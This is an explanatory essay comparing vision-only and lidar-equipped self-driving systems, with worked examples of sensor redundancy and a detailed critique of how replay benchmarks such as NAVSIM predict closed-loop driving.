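Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued for vision-only driving at a conference in June 2021. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), he called it "unscalable" to build and maintain detailed lidar maps of every road. He claimed that Tesla's vision system had become a hundred times better than its radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". People drive by sight, and he said Tesla's recent work had shown that a neural network could also estimate distance and speed from video. He conceded that vision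 alone is technically harder, but a working vision-only system could in principle drive anywhere.

Karpathy also cited a tweet, quoted by Yoney, in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk chose vision because he considered it more precise.

Tesla's other advantage was the number of camera-equipped cars it had sold. It had used their recordings to build a training set of a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. Engineers wrote more than 200 triggers to find moments worth studying, such as when the camera and radar disagreed. They then ran each new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Radar still helped Tesla label data and find errors. Karpathy explained that offline software has "the benefit of hindsight" when it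 combines sensors.

Cost matters more for cars sold to the public than for robotaxis. In the comments on Templeton's blog post *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (Brad Ideas, 2019), one reader calculated that a $5,000 lidar adds only a penny a mile to the cost of a robotaxi, assuming 500,000 miles of use. Another put the cost of equipping Tesla's cars at $2 billion, enough for 400,000 lidars at $5,000 each. Templeton answered that manufacturers were aiming for less than $100 per lidar once they produced millions of units.

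DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* reports that Musk went further in 2025, arguing that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data conflicts with the cameras'. In early 2026 he shared processed camera images as evidence that Tesla's system can see at night and in strong glare.

In October 2026, however, Musk named hard-to-see pets as the main obstacle to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night, giving the example of "grey kittens" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*). Tesla had just moved the closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., still an hour earlier than at the service's launch in June 2025. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Tesla planned to extend the service to 24-hour operation, faster roads and more kinds of weather over the rest of the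 year. Musk's remark shows that detection in poor light limited the current system, but it doesn't rule out a software solution.

### The case for several sensors

Waymo draws the opposite conclusion from its own driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor "indispensable" and says cameras "aren't enough". Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to DonanımHaber.

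In August 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed recordings of children and dogs running on dark roads. According to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), the lidar tracked them clearly while the cameras struggled. These recordings show what lidar can add, but Waymo chose them, so they don't show how often it helps.

Eight cameras are also a poor check on each other because they share weaknesses. A TechTalks reader pointed out that they can all fail together when a car leaves a tunnel into bright sunlight. Rain and dirt can cover several lenses at once, and a driverless car has nobody on board to notice. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) reports that Tesla has fitted washers to the side cameras of some robotaxis and is considering lasers to clear water from lenses.

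Karpathy's objection to detailed maps doesn't rule out lidar either. A lidar can detect an obstacle on an unmapped road, as the same reader noted. Developers can also use lidar only during training, to give a camera network accurate distances to learn from. Templeton mentions that comma.ai trained and tested its networks this way.

Templeton also answered the argument that people drive by sight. He accepted that networks can learn to judge depth and to work at night, but doubted that they could yet do so reliably enough for a developer to trust them with customers' lives. He argued that lidar would have saved two drivers killed while using Autopilot, because it will detect a large barrier in the car's path even if it can't identify it.

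A kitten is much harder for lidar to detect than a barrier. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) presents lidar as the answer to Musk's problem, but lidar may return very few points from a kitten. If the car that returned 39 points at 63 metres presented a surface of 1.8 by 1.5 metres, a kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 high has a ninetieth of that area. It would return about two points at 27 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 40 km/h. A denser lidar would do better, but the software would still have to distinguish a few low points from the road surface. DonanımHaber notes that a Waymo car once ran over a cat despite all its sensors.

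### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose the cameras miss one object in 1,000, a lidar also misses one in 1,000, and the car responds if either detects an object. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one object in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a parked van that hides most of a child. These shared misses alone occur once in 10,000 objects. The other misses coincide less than once in a million objects, so they hardly matter. The result depends almost entirely on the shared part:

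| Misses with a shared cause | Objects that both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If the lidar also misses a tenth of the objects the cameras miss, adding it makes misses ten times rarer, instead of the thousand times rarer they would be if the sensors failed independently. A better lidar would barely improve this unless it detected some of the objects that both sensors now miss.

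Testers can estimate the shared part by taking objects the cameras missed and counting how many the lidar missed too. Among 1,000 such objects, the lidar should miss about one if the misses are independent and about 100 if a tenth are shared. Testers need a separate record of which objects were there, which they can get, for example, by placing the objects on a test track. If annotators label only what appears in the camera or lidar data, the test will leave out the objects that both sensors missed.

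If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If each sensor raises one every ten hours, the car brakes for nothing about every five hours. Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all of these false alarms but almost doubles the misses, from one object in 1,000 for a single sensor to about two. With three such sensors, the car can brake when any two agree. It then misses about three objects in a million if the sensors' misses are independent, and a false alarm from one sensor is no longer enough to make it brake.

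### When the sensors disagree

Software can also weigh each sensor's report by how reliable that sensor is in the present conditions, which answers Musk's question better than always believing the same sensor. In an invented example, one stretch of road in 10,000 has a stationary obstacle. The cameras miss 1% of obstacles in normal light and 80% when facing a low sun, and they rarely raise false alarms. The radar detects 90% of obstacles but also reports one on 1% of empty stretches, because of bridges and manhole covers. The lidar detects 99% and reports an obstacle on one empty stretch in 100,000.

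If the cameras report nothing and one other sensor reports an obstacle, the probability that it is really there is:

| Sensor reporting an obstacle | Normal light | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.009% | 0.7% |
| Lidar | 9% | 89% |

Tesla had good reason to believe the cameras over a radar this unreliable about stationary objects. That reason doesn't apply to a lidar with few false alarms. Even in normal light, a 9% chance of an obstacle is enough to justify slowing down, and when the cameras face a low sun, the lidar is probably right. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent within each kind of light, so a developer would need to measure how often the sensors fail together.

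### What CLOCs-R found at each distance

Beuck and colleagues measured how much a camera and radar add to a lidar, which is the reverse of adding lidar to a vision-only car. A lidar detector and an image detector each propose boxes. A small network then gives every lidar box a new confidence score, based on its distance, its overlap with the camera's boxes, both detectors' scores and any radar returns nearby. The network can't add objects that the lidar detector missed.

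They tested this on 17,669 cars up to 200 metres away, all recorded in clear weather by day. The average precision for boxes seen from above was:

| Sensors | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–100 m | 100–200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.975 | 0.847 | 0.725 | 0.277 |
| Lidar and camera | 0.974 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.267 |
| Lidar, camera and radar | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.706 | 0.271 |
| All three, revised scoring | 0.974 | 0.874 | 0.727 | 0.298 |

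Combining the sensors helped between 30 and 50 metres, but beyond 50 metres the original design did worse than lidar alone. The researchers revised the network to adjust the lidar detector's score instead of replacing it. This recovered the loss, but they made the change after analysing the test results. On a second measure, based on the distance between box centres, the revised version and lidar alone did not differ significantly beyond 50 metres. Most of the distant cars came from a little over two minutes of a single drive, so other roads could give different results.

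Radar added very little at long range, partly because a radar return was only weak evidence that a detection was a real car. Between 100 and 200 metres, 62% of real cars had a return nearby, but so did 39% of false detections. A return therefore multiplies the odds that a detection is a real car by only 1.6.

Distance causes both cameras and lidar to miss cars, since a distant car covers few pixels and receives few laser pulses. Between 100 and 200 metres, only 8% of real cars had a well-placed camera box with a confidence above 0.5, compared with 97% within 30 metres. In the scenes that the researchers held back for tuning, 49% of the cars between 100 and 200 metres away returned no lidar points.

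The study also supports Musk's claim that a weak sensor can harm a strong one, although here the weak sensor was the camera. Some test scenes passed through tunnels where the camera image was very dark, and the training data had no such scenes. In those test scenes, lidar alone scored 0.461 beyond 50 metres on the second measure, while the original combination of lidar and camera scored 0.346. The revised scoring, with radar, reached 0.431, so much of the harm came from how the software combined the sensors.

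Radar should help most at night and in bad weather, which this test left out. Beuck and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding radar to lidar raised the score beyond 75 metres at night from 0.464 to 0.550, but lowered it in heavy rain. In another study, a radar detector scored 0.445 in heavy snow and a lidar detector scored 0.297. CenterFusion, their most relevant example for a vision-only car, attaches radar returns to objects the camera has already found. It greatly reduced errors in speed but barely raised the mAP, because it can't recover objects the camera missed.

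### Lidar that measures speed

Some newer lidars measure both the distance to each point and how fast it is moving towards or away from the sensor. They do this by sending out laser light of changing frequency and comparing the reflection with a copy of the original light.

*AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) provides 575 ten-second recordings from such lidars, with objects labelled up to 400 metres away. All but one of its authors work for Aeva, which makes the sensors. Between 200 and 400 metres, an object returns about 13 to 15 points on average, often too few to show a clear shape. But points moving together at 20 m/s stand out from a stationary background.

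The researchers trained four detectors with and without the speed measurements. With the measurements, single-frame average precision for moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for one detector and from 0.50 to 0.72 for the best. For moving pedestrians, the best detector improved from 0 to 0.42, but two of the four stayed near zero. Combining five frames also helps detectors find distant objects, but it takes half a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 13 metres.

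Measuring speed helps less with two important dangers, stopped cars and pedestrians crossing the road. A stopped car has the same speed as the road around it. When a pedestrian walks straight across the road 100 metres ahead, her walking hardly changes her distance from the self-driving car, so the lidar measures almost none of her speed.

The scores also leave out every object with fewer than five lidar points. In the held-back scenes of CLOCs-R, 66% of the cars between 100 and 200 metres had fewer than five. When Beuck and colleagues left those cars out, their lidar detector's score rose from 0.313 to 0.817. Long-range lidar results are therefore hard to compare unless the tests counted the same kinds of objects. AevaScenes also compares lidar with and without speed measurements, so it doesn't show how much lidar would add to cameras.

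### Comparing Waymo's fleet with Tesla's

Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they add 50 million each quarter. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, and MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that it claimed nearly two million by October.

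Two million miles are too few to establish the rate of serious crashes. Even if none had happened in that distance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one per 670,000 miles.

The crash reports don't settle the matter either. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* counts 22 incident reports from Tesla by August. Over 380,000 miles, that would be one per 17,000 miles, but some of the reports concern cars with safety monitors, whose miles are not in that total. Two incidents in Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) aren't evidence about what the cameras can detect, because in one a pickup truck hit a stationary Tesla and in the other a remote operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade.

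More sensors don't prevent every error. Waymo recalled its fleet after a car failed to retain a police officer's signal to stop when traffic blocked its view of him, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

The two fleets also differ in more than their sensors. Waymo uses detailed maps and can operate around the clock, while Tesla's Austin service stopped at 11 p.m. in October, so Tesla's record lacks many of the hours when lidar should help most. Their software, roads and remote assistance differ too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people are in its cars to be injured. If one fleet is safer, any of these differences could be part of the reason.

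### The bollards in Austin

In August 2026, a passenger's video showed how hard it can be to tell whether a sensor was at fault in even a single collision. A Tesla robotaxi in Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat, turned towards a section of road closed off by flexible plastic bollards. It stopped, crept forward, backed up and crept forward again, then pushed through the bollards and drove on. Nobody was hurt. Street View images show that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024.

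Commentators disagree about why the Tesla robotaxi hit the bollards. Fakti.bg's *Автономна Tesla премина през разделителни колчета с пътници на борда* links the collision to Tesla's reliance on cameras without lidar or detailed maps. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* suggests the fault lay in the mapping rather than the sensors, and notes that a remote operator may have approved the manoeuvre. A user's post on ifeng, *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), cites the car's repeated stops as evidence that the system had detected the bollards, but acknowledges that the video can't establish the cause.

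The stops make it less likely that the car simply failed to detect the bollards, though it could also have stopped because it was unsure where the lane went. If it had detected them, it misclassified them or wrongly decided to continue, and lidar might have made no difference. If it lost track of them as they came close to the bumper, a lidar covering that area could have helped. An accurate map could have marked the area as closed, whichever sensors the car had. Tesla could narrow down the cause using the car's object list, its planned paths and any commands from a remote operator.

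### Testing the same car with and without lidar

A developer can measure the effect of lidar by fitting it to test cars and training two versions of the software on the same recordings, one with the lidar data and one without. Testers then adjust both versions to produce the same number of false alarms per hour and count the objects that each detects too late for the car to stop. They should include small objects and report the results separately for night, glare, rain and each distance.

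Switching off the lidar in software trained to use it would be an unfair test of cameras alone. Beuck and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the camera from their combined system. Only 78 of about 50,000 confident training examples lacked an overlapping camera box, so the network had almost no training without one.

If lidar prevents misses mainly at night, the developer can add lidar or limit the vision-only car to daylight. If most of the dangerous misses remain when the car uses both cameras and lidar, driving more slowly may help more than adding lidar, because the car can then stop within either sensor's working range.

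## Replaying recorded drives and judging what the replay shows

To compare two versions of the software, such as one with lidar data and one without, developers usually start by replaying recorded drives and noting what each version reports and plans. Engineers call this *open-loop* testing because the software's decisions can't change the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the car's decisions change what its cameras record next.

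### Running a replay test

According to *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, a guide from the car-industry standards organisation ASAM, testers first decide what counts as success, such as the share of objects that the system must detect. They also specify the operating domain, then search petabytes of recordings for drives that belong to it. They choose a set amount of driving for each condition, because a random selection would include too little of the rare ones. If 150 of 10,000 recorded hours contain rain at night, 100 hours picked at random will include only about an hour and a half of those conditions.

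The recordings then need labels for the objects actually present. Software can propose labels, but people have to check a sample of the recordings without seeing the software's labels, because a labelling network may miss the same objects as the network under test.

Next, the testers run the same version of the software on every drive. They start each replay several seconds before the moment of interest so that the tracker has some history. Early in development they mostly use ordinary computers, which can replay many drives in parallel. Later they use the car's own computer, because replay on an ordinary one doesn't limit the time spent on each image. If each image of a crowded scene takes 130 milliseconds to process and a new one arrives every 100, the car has to skip almost a quarter of them. Testers can also deliberately corrupt the sensor data to check how it affects the software.

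When the results are in, the testers compare the two versions object by object. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pedestrians:

| | New version detects in time | New version detects too late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects in time | 945 | 15 |
| Old version detects too late or never | 20 | 20 |

The old version detected 960 pedestrians in time and the new one 965. Of these, 20 were detected in time only by the new version and 15 only by the old one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if the versions were equally good. The 15 pedestrians that only the old version detected in time are more informative. Engineers call such cases regressions, and someone should look at each one. The network may have stopped reporting the person, the tracker may have dropped the person, or the label may be wrong. Running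 the old version again also helps, because small differences in timing can change a result even when the software is the same.

After the developers fix the regressions, they replay the whole set, because a fix that helps the software detect one pedestrian can make it miss another. After many rounds, they will have tuned the software to these 1,000 pedestrians, so the testers need to hold back some recordings for a final check.

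Replay is very good for testing perception, though planning is much harder to test this way. The images contain real glare, dirt and rain, and both software versions receive the same ones, so a difference in the results comes from the software. What the planner would have done afterwards doesn't affect whether a network detects a pedestrian in a particular image. Testers can therefore use recordings to measure detection range, confusions between objects and changes of class, at least for the cameras that made the recordings.

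### The next image comes from the human's path

Suppose the software misjudges the direction of the lane and plans a path that points 0.5 degrees too far to the right. At 15 m/s, the car would travel 45 metres in three seconds and end up 0.39 metres too far to the right (45 × sin 0.5°). In a replay at ten frames per second, the car travels only 1.5 metres between images, which gives a sideways error of 1.3 centimetres. The next image shows the road from the human driver's position, so the error disappears. Over three seconds, the replay produces 30 separate, harmless errors of 1.3 centimetres.

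A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. With a constant error of 0.5 degrees, it would leave the lane after 6.5 seconds. The software might well detect the drift and steer back before then, but the replay can't show whether it would, because the recording contains no image taken from 0.39 metres further right.

The human driver's path can also make the perception software look better than it is. If the driver moved left before passing a parked van, the cameras recorded a child behind it earlier than they would have from the right of the lane, where the software might have stayed.

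### Other road users do not react

Suppose the software brakes at 3 m/s² where the human driver kept a steady speed, and another car was following 15 metres behind at the same speed. In the replay, the following car keeps its recorded speed and hits the braking car after 3.2 seconds. A real driver would have slowed down, so many scoring methods exclude collisions that are not the tested car's fault.

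The opposite mistake, in which a replay makes bad driving look good, is harder to correct. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car. It may look safe in a replay because the other car carries on as recorded, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve. They also point out that very cautious software does well in a replay, although in real traffic it might wait forever for a gap.

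### A valid choice can count as an error

Older scores measure the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. That makes sense only if there is one right path. Suppose a cone stands in the middle of a wide road, and half of all drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of it and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. Software that always passes on the left matches half of the recordings and is 3 metres off in the rest. Software that drives straight into the cone is 1.5 metres off every time. Both have an average error of 1.5 metres. If the score squares each error before averaging, the software that hits the cone gets the better score, 2.25 against 4.5.

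The same thing can happen in training. Guan and colleagues warn that training a network to match the recorded path can penalize valid alternatives and lead the network to average them.

### Missing recoveries and the growth of errors

Good drivers rarely let the car drift half a metre to the side while it is still turning the wrong way, so recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem for training, because small errors accumulate and the data hardly shows how to correct them. It is equally a problem for testing, because the replay never puts the software in those positions.

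Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit in 2010 on how serious this can become for software that learns by imitating an expert. They assumed that in the states the expert reaches, the imitator chooses a wrong action in a share ε of steps on average, and that each step adds a penalty between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the imitator's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*² × ε, however the imitator behaves in states the expert never reaches.

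The limit grows with the square of *T* because the first mistake can affect every later step. Until that mistake, the imitator is in states the expert also reaches. Afterwards it may be in an unfamiliar state, and in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore lead to *T* wrong actions, one at step 2 to *T* − 1, and so on. If the chance of a mistake is ε at every step, the expected total in this worst case is about *T*² × ε / 2. The proven limit is twice as high because the mistakes might be concentrated in the early steps.

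With one mistake in 10,000 steps and ten steps per second, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly:

| Length of drive | Recovers at once | Recovers after 2 seconds | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 seconds | 0.1 | 2 | 50 |

The values in the last column grow a hundredfold when the drive is ten times longer. They are a worst case, not a forecast, since most software can correct some of its mistakes. A replay measures only ε, and two versions with the same ε could still differ by a factor of 25 over 100 seconds, depending on how well they recover from mistakes.

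In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The software drives, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the software and let it drive again. If the software learns to imitate the expert well in these states too, and the expert could correct any single mistake within a few steps, the expected cost grows only in proportion to *T*.

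Recorded drives alone can't supply these examples, because the images have to come from wherever the software took the car. Developers need either a real car with someone ready to take over or a simulator that can produce the view from there.

### Early evidence

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with the same prediction error on recordings could drive very differently. The correlation between prediction error and driving performance improved considerably when they chose the recordings and the error measure more carefully.

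Later results cast further doubt on the simple distance scores. Wang and colleagues recall that in a 2023 planning competition, the method that came first on recordings performed poorly in closed loop. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that another planner from that time scored well on recordings by following the middle of the lane and largely ignoring other road users. On nuScenes, a popular dataset, even a small network without camera images competed with full driving systems, using only the car's own motion and the navigation command.

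As with the planner that received blank images, this works because most driving is steady. If a driver accelerates gently at 0.3 m/s², a prediction that assumes constant speed is off by only 1.35 metres after three seconds.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest because they concern scores that measure distance from the human driver's path. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether tests on recordings adequately reflect driving on the road, but by then many researchers had switched to scores based on where the planned path leads.

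### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The best known of these newer tests is NAVSIM. As *DriveDPO* (2025) describes it, the test set contains about 12,000 moments from real drives. For each one the software receives sensor data and up to 1.5 seconds of history, and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and calculates:

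score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

"No collision" counts only collisions that are the car's fault, and "time to collision" measures whether the car keeps a safe margin. Each part ranges from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable plan with a progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, and a plan that leaves the road scores 0. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

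This removes the problem with the cone, because passing it on either side can score well and hitting it scores 0. But the car still starts where the human was, and a heading error of 0.5 degrees at 15 m/s puts it only 0.52 metres off course after four seconds, so it stays in its lane. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version of the test, in which the car plans again from artificial images of the road near the human's position four seconds later. The surrounding traffic can also react in this version.

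### Comparing NAVSIM with closed-loop driving

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues at Bosch examined whether a good NAVSIM score predicts good driving in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The researchers collected published results for 15 planners and found complete scores for eight:

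| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision measure | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

They calculated a rank correlation, which compares the order of the planners in the two tests. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences between each planner's two ranks add up to 8, so with eight planners the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (8 × 63), or 0.90. In a separate group of seven planners, the old distance error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving. A negative correlation is expected, because a smaller error should mean better driving, but with seven planners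 it could easily be chance.

The collision measure alone reached only 0.45, while progress reached 0.83. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the measure could hardly separate them. Its lower figure therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less.

SafeDrive did best on the collision measure but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it lost points because it drove too cautiously and slowly. But they also say that the version of the Bench2Drive score they used for these eight planners counts slow driving separately, so this explanation needs checking.

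Eight planners is also a small sample. The true rank correlation could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.98, and the correlation for the collision measure from about −0.4 to 0.9. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which are in the same order in both tests. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.6, and developers usually have to choose between versions that perform similarly. Bench2Drive results also vary by about five points from one run to the next, and most published results come from a single run.

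Bench2Drive is an imperfect measure of driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that planners given target points along the route learn to steer towards them as a shortcut. The comparison therefore shows how well a replay predicts driving in one simulator, and nobody has published a similar comparison with real-road driving for these planners.

### Driving from memory

Löwens and colleagues tested NAVSIM more directly. They took DrivoR, a planner that normally uses cameras, and withheld all images of the scene in which it had to drive. In their place it received stored image features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. These contain the layout of the road but nothing about the current traffic or the colour of the lights. The planner also received the car's speed, and in NAVSIM its acceleration. They then repeated the test in Bench2Drive:

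| Input | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 11.6 |

The planner scored higher on NAVSIM than five of the eight planners in the comparison above, although it received no information about cars or pedestrians in the current scene. Even its collision measure fell only from 99.0 to 98.3.

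Löwens and colleagues attribute this mainly to the car's initial motion. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can continue braking based on that motion and its memory of the junction. The planner also drove more slowly where it remembered dense traffic, and a slow car encounters few others in four seconds. In Bench2Drive, each route starts with the car standing still and lasts much longer, so neither the initial motion nor driving slowly helps much.

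The memory planner is a deliberate trick that no developer would put on the road. The ordinary version with cameras raises a more practical doubt. It scored 93.7 on NAVSIM but only 61.0 on Bench2Drive, and adding it to the eight planners would lower the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.58. Löwens and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain it for Bench2Drive, which may have lowered its score there, but a correlation that falls this much when one planner is added is not a firm basis for decisions.

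### Failing simple turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what a replay can miss. The title, Chinese slang for "utterly awful", refers to how leading planners handled an ordinary 90-degree turn.

Four leading planners turned successfully in 86 to 95% of 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. On 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real streets, the same four planners passed between 9 and 68%, depending on the planner and the simulator. With two more planners included, the average was 36%. The human drivers' own recorded drives passed 88 to 100% when replayed under the same rules.

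Most failures were unrelated to traffic. The car typically left the road, hit something beside it or didn't take the turn at all. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles that were the car's fault.

NAVSIM's samples are a weak test of turning. In about half of the turns, the car is already partway through, and the planner only has to continue the motion. When the turn has not yet begun, driving straight for four seconds rarely takes the car off the road. In one sample, the human driver turned 50 degrees to the right, and a plan that went almost straight still scored 0.95.

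Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions before each turn in one simulator to find out where the turns went wrong. The same planner often passed from some positions and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, the car's heading in most runs that later failed was within 2 degrees of its heading in runs that passed. The difference grew inside the junction, where the planner corrected a small heading error too weakly.

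To confirm this, they turned the car by 4 degrees at the entrance, which made three planners fail between 18 and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed. The harmful direction differed between planners. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They also reran 71 failed turns, rotating each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. The car then passed 36 of these turns, compared with only 3 when they applied the same rotation in a random direction.

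The simulators probably caused some of the failures. Planners passed 64% of turns on average in the simulator their developers had used, but only 36% elsewhere, and replacing the program that turns plans into steering halved the number of turns one planner passed. The 36% pass rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often these planners would fail on a real street. A comparison by Gao and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it uses the same planner in the same simulator. Inside junctions, the plan strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3% of images when they placed the car where the human had been, and in 12% when the planner drove there by itself.

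The training experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers took the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that is not designed for turns at junctions, and retrained 5% of it. Training on recorded drives raised its success in one simulator from 19 to 51% of turns. They then applied DAgger, letting the network drive in the simulator and labelling each position with a path back to the line the human had taken, which raised success to 76%. Over both stages, success also rose from 11 to 56% and from 3 to 47% in the two simulators that the researchers had not used for training. Leaving out the examples from the network's own driving lowered success by between 9 and 15 percentage points in each simulator.

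Developers apparently have to let the software make its own mistakes if they want it to learn to recover from them, because artificial mistakes were a poor substitute. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line and trained the network to return. The network then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a network trained equally long without pushes recovered from 14. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the other network in any of the simulators, and in one its pass rate was about 17 percentage points lower.

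### Using replay scores as a first filter

Supporters of the newer replay scores can point out that Guan and colleagues describe NAVSIM only as a scalable middle ground between comparing paths and full simulation. A replay is quick and repeatable, while a closed-loop test can take hours for each planner and gives a slightly different result every time. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo which found that, within one family of planners, error on recordings and failures in closed loop fall together in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. This relationship did not hold between different designs.

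A developer who compares successive versions of one planner thus has better reason to trust a replay score than someone who ranks planners from different laboratories. Low scores are more informative than high ones. A planner that keeps its current speed and direction scores 20.7 on NAVSIM, and testers can reject it without running a simulator. But a score above 90 can come from a planner that can't see the traffic or from one that fails most turns, so it only justifies going on to a closed-loop test. Testers should report the parts of the score separately, since the total doesn't show whether a planner gained by avoiding collisions or by driving faster.

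### Shadow mode

A developer with many cars on the road can also test new software without storing whole drives, as Tesla did when it ran new networks in customers' cars. In this *shadow mode*, a person drives while the new software makes plans that the car doesn't carry out, and the car sends back data from moments when the plans differ from what the driver did.

The great advantage of testing new software in cars while people drive them is the number and variety of situations. Templeton wrote in *Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say* (2019) that Tesla could use a fleet of 400,000 cars to test new software in real traffic, "though mainly in an instantaneous way". His post is short and old, and Tesla's methods may have changed since, but this limitation exists whenever a person is driving. The person's steering determines what the cameras record next, so a heading error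 of 0.5 degrees by the software has no effect on later images, just as in a replay. Adding cars provides more starting points, but still doesn't show what would have happened if the software had been driving.

Shadow mode is therefore better at finding unnecessary braking than missed or late braking. If the software would have braked hard and the driver carries on without trouble, the software probably raised a false alarm. Cases in which the driver brakes and the software doesn't, or brakes later, are harder to judge. Suppose a driver at 15 m/s brakes for an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and the software calls for braking half a second later. By then a car under the software's control would have been 32.5 metres from the obstacle, and it would have needed about 19 metres to stop at 6 m/s². The delay would be harmless if the software had called for braking just as soon without the driver braking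 first. It might not have, because it was using images from a car that was already slowing down, and the driver's braking may even have prompted its decision.

Developers can reduce this problem by withholding the car's speed and acceleration from the software for a second or two, or by repeating the moment in a simulator in which the car doesn't brake. They should also check a random sample of the moments when the driver and the software agreed, because both may have missed a cyclist.

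### Recordings of rare events

Ordinary recordings contain so much uneventful driving that a good average score can hide a serious weakness. Several groups have therefore collected recordings of rare or dangerous situations. *Centaur* (2025) presents one such set, navsafe, which contains moments from NAVSIM's test data that match NHTSA's descriptions of situations that typically lead to crashes. People checked the matches. The set consists mostly of moments when the driver changed course or speed so much that the car's past motion did not predict its next movements well. This makes it harder for the software to score well by continuing that motion, although it still starts from the human driver's position.

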